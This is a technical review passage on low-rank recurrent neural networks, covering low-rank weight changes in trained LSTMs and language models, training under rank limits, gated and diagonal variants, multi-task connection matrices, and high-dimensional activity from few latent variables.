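### Low-rank weight changes in language tasks

Schuessler and colleagues first found low-rank weight changes on three tasks with few inputs and outputs, which limits the directions that learning can use. They therefore also trained an LSTM with two layers of 256 units to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Because this network receives words, its input is not low-dimensional. After training, the initial random weights still dominated the connection matrices, and the weight change ΔW had only a few large singular values.

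They then truncated the recurrent weights of both layers and the input weights of the upper layer in two ways:

| What they truncated | Rank needed |
|---|---|
| Only ΔW, keeping the initial weights | 10, for the full final accuracy |
| The whole matrix | More than half of 256, to get close to the final accuracy |

The difference arises because truncating the whole matrix also removes most of the random weights that ΔW is matched to.

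Schuessler and colleagues point out that a trained network could be compressed by storing the low-rank change to its weights instead of the full weights. For a 256 by 256 matrix, a rank-10 change takes 5,120 numbers instead of 65,536, and the initial weights can be recreated from the random seed. But the network still runs with full-rank weights, so the compression does not produce equations for ten latent variables.

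A similar finding in large language models has the same limit. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* is about models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A rank-one approximation of the weight change kept most of the improvement in performance, and the size of the change along that direction grew almost linearly with the number of training steps. This result describes how the weights change during training. The model still contains the full-rank weights it had before that training, so the result does not show whether a few variables can describe its computation.

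### Training with a rank limit

Gradient descent from random weights may not find a solution even when a network's rank is high enough to allow one. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic had this difficulty with rank-two networks. For delayed comparison, they started the low-rank network from the truncated connection matrix of a full-rank network that had already learned the task. For match-to-sample, they did the same and also lengthened the delays in stages, from at most 0.7 seconds to 4 seconds. When Arora and Pillow introduced their regression methods in 2025, they still described fitting and interpreting low-rank networks as an open problem.

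Large networks have training problems, which limiting their rank might ease. Kurtkaya, Harmanli and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning rate collapse prevents training recurrent neural networks at scale* that the largest learning rate at which training works is inversely proportional to the number of units. Dividing the parameters by the network size helped only partly, and larger networks still learned more slowly.

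Memory use is another obstacle. Limiting the rank reduces it because the network then stores only its m and n vectors. Kurtkaya and colleagues studied low-rank networks as a proof of principle for avoiding the collapse, but they expect a full solution to need more work.

Machine-learning researchers had tried low-rank recurrence on harder benchmarks a decade earlier, to save parameters. *Low-Rank Passthrough Neural Networks* (Miceli Barone, 2016) replaced the recurrent matrices of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with low-rank products. In one test, a memory task, the network reads ten random symbols, waits through about 500 blank steps, and must then reproduce the symbols in order.

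A full GRU with 128 units and nearly 50,000 recurrent parameters learned the task slowly. A GRU with purely low-rank matrices did not learn it at ranks below 64, where it has fewer recurrent parameters than the full GRU. Miceli Barone then added a trainable diagonal matrix to each low-rank one, which gave every unit a direct connection to itself. With rank 50 and about 39,000 recurrent parameters, this network reached almost perfect accuracy in fewer than 35,000 training steps, although a rank of 50 out of 128 is not very low.

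The limit mattered less on other tasks. A purely low-rank GRU learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750. Miceli Barone also used a standard image test, in which the network reads the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in scrambled order and must name the digit.

| Recurrent matrices | Units | Rank | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 128 | – | 51,000 | 92.8% |
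| Low-rank | 128 | 24 | 20,200 | 91.8% |
| Low-rank | 512 | 4 | 19,500 | 91.3% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 64 | 24 | 10,300 | 91.9% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 128 | 24 | 20,600 | 93.5% |
| Low-rank plus diagonal | 256 | 24 | 41,200 | 94.7% |

A network with rank-four matrices had well under half the parameters of the full network and came within 1.5 percentage points of its performance. A low-rank network with the diagonal outperformed a full network with the same number of units.

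### Gates and diagonals change the reduction

These networks can have more than four latent variables even when their rank is four, because a gate gives each unit its own leak rate. In the rate equation, every unit leaks at the same rate, so activity along m stays along m as it fades. Suppose two gated units have activity (1, 1), which lies along m, and their gates keep 0.9 and 0.5 of it at each step. With no other input, the activity becomes (0.9, 0.5), then (0.81, 0.25), so its direction changes at each step.

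A gated network can use many dimensions of its state even if all its matrices have a very low rank. Miceli Barone used this to combine a long memory with small matrices, since most of the state passes unchanged from step to step. But the step in the original derivation that removed the perpendicular part of the activity no longer works for gated networks.

A diagonal matrix causes the same problem without any gates. In a linear network, if the diagonal entry for unit i is $d_i$, the unit decays at the rate $1-d_i$ instead of 1. Units with equal entries still move together along their part of each m vector, so if the diagonal has q different values, a rank-R network needs up to qR latent variables. Training can give every unit a different value, in which case even a rank-one network has as many latent variables as units. The change that made the long-memory task learnable therefore also prevents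 the network from being reduced to a small set of equations.

Neither set of experiments tried to reduce the network's dynamics to equations in a few variables. Miceli Barone measured accuracy and training speed, and Schuessler and colleagues measured singular values and accuracy for the film-review LSTM. To get a flow field for a network of this type, one could group units with similar gates or diagonal entries and treat each group as a population, or fit an ordinary low-rank network to the activity. Neither approach guarantees a small number of variables.

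### The number of overlaps

Suppose that a reduction does work and gives a network of rank ten. The network's builder, or the researcher who fitted it, still has to say how it solves the task. Ger and Barak restricted most of their theory of learning to rank one because higher ranks have so many overlaps. With one input and one output, a rank-R network has 2R + 2 vectors, so the number of overlaps is

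$$\frac{(2R+2)(2R+3)}{2} = (R+1)(2R+3)$$

Of these, $(R+1)^2$ determine a linear network's output. The last column of the table gives the number of points needed to cover the flow field with 30 values along each latent variable, as Beiran and colleagues did for the Van der Pol oscillator.

| Rank | All overlaps | Overlaps that set a linear network's output | Grid points for the flow field |
|---|---|---|---|
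| 1 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 36 | 16 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 105 | 49 | 729 million |
| 10 | 253 | 121 | 590 trillion |

These numbers are small for one input, but a rank-ten network with 20 inputs and one output has 41 vectors and 861 overlaps. If the units fall into two populations, each has its own covariances, which doubles the count.

Ger and Barak note that simulating the overlaps takes far less computation than simulating the full network. Dynamics with many latent variables are still hard for a person to visualize, because a flow field can be drawn on paper only in two dimensions or, with some effort, three. A rank-ten network has 45 planes spanned by pairs of latent variables, but the flow on each plane depends on the values of the other eight variables.

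The K-back networks already exceed this limit at four items. Researchers who want to explain a phenomenon therefore often begin with the smallest ranks. For example, *A ghost mechanism* (2025) traces abrupt learning after a long plateau to "ghosts", places where the flow is very slow because fixed points are close to forming, like the slow passage near κ = −0.88 in the one-bit memory. It starts with networks of rank one and two, where the analysis is easiest to interpret, and then moves to full-rank ones.

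### Splitting a large task into parts

The count overstates the difficulty if the network consists of small parts that can be understood separately. The flip-flop network with one population per channel is the ideal case. With ten channels, it has rank ten and $3^{10}$ = 59,049 fixed points, of which 1,024 are stable. Each latent variable follows the same equation as the one-bit memory, so every fixed point of the network is a combination of that equation's three fixed points, and there is no need to list them all.

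Trained networks are less neat, but there is evidence that they reuse parts. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single networks on 20 tasks and found clusters of units specialised for different cognitive processes. Driscoll (2022), in *Multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied the dynamics of networks trained on a set of sensorimotor and cognitive tasks. The motifs are pieces of a flow field, such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, that recur in several tasks. Tasks that require remembering a continuous quantity, such as an angle, can share one ring attractor.

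One network of this kind has 256 units and 20 inputs, 15 of which only indicate which task to perform. If it used a separate mechanism for every task, there would be 15 to understand. Shared motifs reduce that number, but according to *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), establishing that two tasks share a motif is usually done by analyzing the dynamics in detail for each task and each phase of a trial.

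The same work applied a faster diagnostic, which locates the input values where the geometry of learning changes, to all 15 tasks. The patterns it found differed between tasks, but the diagnostic alone could not establish that the tasks shared a motif. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the same type of network for a single task, in which the network holds a stimulus in memory.

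None of these networks had a limit on rank. Their motifs are evidence that large networks can have a small repertoire of dynamics, but not that a few outer products in the connection matrix produce each motif.

### Many tasks in one connection matrix

Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, worked out what happens if the connections do have that form. A task in their theory is a minimal computation, such as storing a bit or producing a rhythm. Each of P tasks has its own rank-R matrix, and the connection matrix is the weighted sum

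$$J = \frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D_\mu \sum_{r=1}^{R} m^{(\mu,r)}\, n^{(\mu,r)T}$$

where $D_\mu$ sets the strength of task μ. All entries are Gaussian with mean zero, and the vectors of different tasks are independent. In a large network, the vectors of different tasks are therefore almost perpendicular, and one might expect P separate systems that do not affect one another.

All tasks use the same units and share one average gain, so they compete as the eigenvectors of a single Gaussian population do. In a linear network, the tasks would be separate. For example, if one task is an oscillation with eigenvalues 2 ± 0.8i and the other stores a bit with eigenvalue 1.5, the stored value fades once the oscillation has settled.

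Marschall and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two such tasks. The state first moved towards one of the bit's two stable points, then fell back to zero as the oscillation grew. The strongest task suppressed the others whatever the starting state.

With many tasks, the small overlaps between their vectors also add up. If every $D_\mu$ is 1, the m entries have variance 1 and the n entries have variance σ², the entries of J vary as much as those of a random matrix with

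$$g^2 = \frac{P R\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

For rank-two tasks with σ² = 5, as in the ring attractor example, g reaches 1 at 100 tasks in a network of 1,000 units. This is only a rough guide to when chaos begins, since the entries of J aren't independent. In the simulations, the activity of a dominant oscillation shrank gradually as Marschall and colleagues added tasks, then collapsed at a certain ratio of tasks to units. All activity was then chaotic and no task dominated, although the connections were built only from the tasks.

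An input cannot select a task in such a network, because it lowers the gain for every task by the same factor. Raising $D_\mu$ for the desired task above a threshold selects that task, and a small increase is enough. Just above the threshold, single units still fluctuate chaotically, but the task's latent variables are nearly free of noise because the fluctuations cancel in the average over units. A larger increase removes the chaos. The threshold rises with the number of tasks the network holds.

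Costacurta and colleagues perform the same operation with their neuromodulatory signals. Marschall and colleagues suggest that loops through the thalamus could also carry it out in the brain, with the thalamus adjusting the gain of the neurons that belong to each task.

In the theory, a network that holds 100 rank-two tasks has a connection matrix of rank 200, but two equations describe its main activity while one task is selected. The overlaps between all m and n vectors form a matrix with 40,000 entries, of which only the 400 within tasks are nonzero on average. A reader could therefore study one task at a time with two-dimensional plots.

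But Marschall and colleagues built this structure in by hand. They assume that tasks share no vectors, whereas the trained multi-task networks reuse motifs. They also leave out each task's inputs and outputs. Only one task can be active at a time, and running two at once would require several populations.

### High-dimensional activity from two latent variables

A small number of latent variables might also seem unable to produce the activity seen in large recordings. In mouse visual cortex, the variance of the activity is spread over a very large number of directions. The $n$th largest variance falls off roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, with α ≈ 1.04 for responses to natural images and α ≈ 1.14 for spontaneous activity.

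Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, built a rank-two network that comes close. Each unit has an angle $\theta_i$ on a ring, and the connections are $J_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt2\,\pi}{N}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j-\pi/4)$. A unit is either on, with rate 1, if its activation is at least zero, or off. The shift of π/4 makes each unit excite most strongly the units an eighth of a turn away from it. For very many units, the latent variables follow

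$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\frac{\kappa}{\|\kappa\|}$$

The distance from the origin settles at 1, and the state then moves around the circle at one radian per time constant, so a turn takes about 6.3τ. At any moment, half of the units are on, and this half rotates with the state. The activations lie in a plane, but the firing rates do not. When Schmutz and colleagues solved for the share of the variance along each direction, they found equal pairs:

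$$\frac{4}{\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{9\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{9\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{25\pi^2},\ \dots$$

The first two directions hold 81% of the variance and the first four hold 90%, but it takes about 40 to reach 99% and about 400 to reach 99.9%. The network has no noise or chaos, and all the extra dimensions come from the units' sharp threshold, which a smooth function such as tanh would soften. The model has α = 2, so its variances still fall off faster than those of the recordings.

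Schmutz and colleagues then asked how many latent variables a given spectrum implies. They conjecture that for d latent variables spread evenly over a sphere, random weights and units whose output rises as the p-th power of their input above a threshold,

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2p+1}{d-1}$$

Simulations matched the formula for two, three and four latent variables. For the step function, p = 0, so d = 2 gives α = 2, as in the ring. An α of 1.14 would mean about 8 latent variables if the neurons were steps, and about 22 if they were rectified linear. The spectrum alone cannot give the number of latent variables, because nobody knows the right p in advance.

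They estimated it from the activity by splitting the recorded neurons at random into two sets and using one to predict the other. The prediction passes through a few latent variables, and each predicted neuron's activity is a weighted sum of them followed by a single nonlinearity. Because the two sets contain different neurons, the method ignores variability that neurons do not share. On simulated data from a ring model with a rectified linear output, it recovered the two latent variables and explained all of the variance, which a linear method could not do with two variables.

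Schmutz and colleagues tested whether a few latent variables could account for recordings of about 19,000 neurons each from the visual cortex of awake mice. A few latent variables were enough for the responses to drifting gratings and for activity without a stimulus, even though the activity was high-dimensional. They were not enough for the responses to 1,866 natural images, which is direct evidence against a low-rank description in that setting. The successful fits do not show that connections within the visual cortex generate these latent variables.

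Marschall and colleagues offer other explanations for high-dimensional spontaneous activity. A network might switch among many tasks, each with its own small set of directions, or it might be in the chaotic state in which no task dominates. They suggest telling the two apart by how the dimension grows with the length of the recording. In the chaotic state, the dimension grew quickly and then levelled off. When the simulated network switched among 150 tasks, spending 80 time constants on each, the dimension grew more slowly, but with enough tasks it could end up far higher. The ring network of Schmutz and colleagues would give a third pattern, in which the dimension stops growing after a single turn because the activity then repeats exactly.
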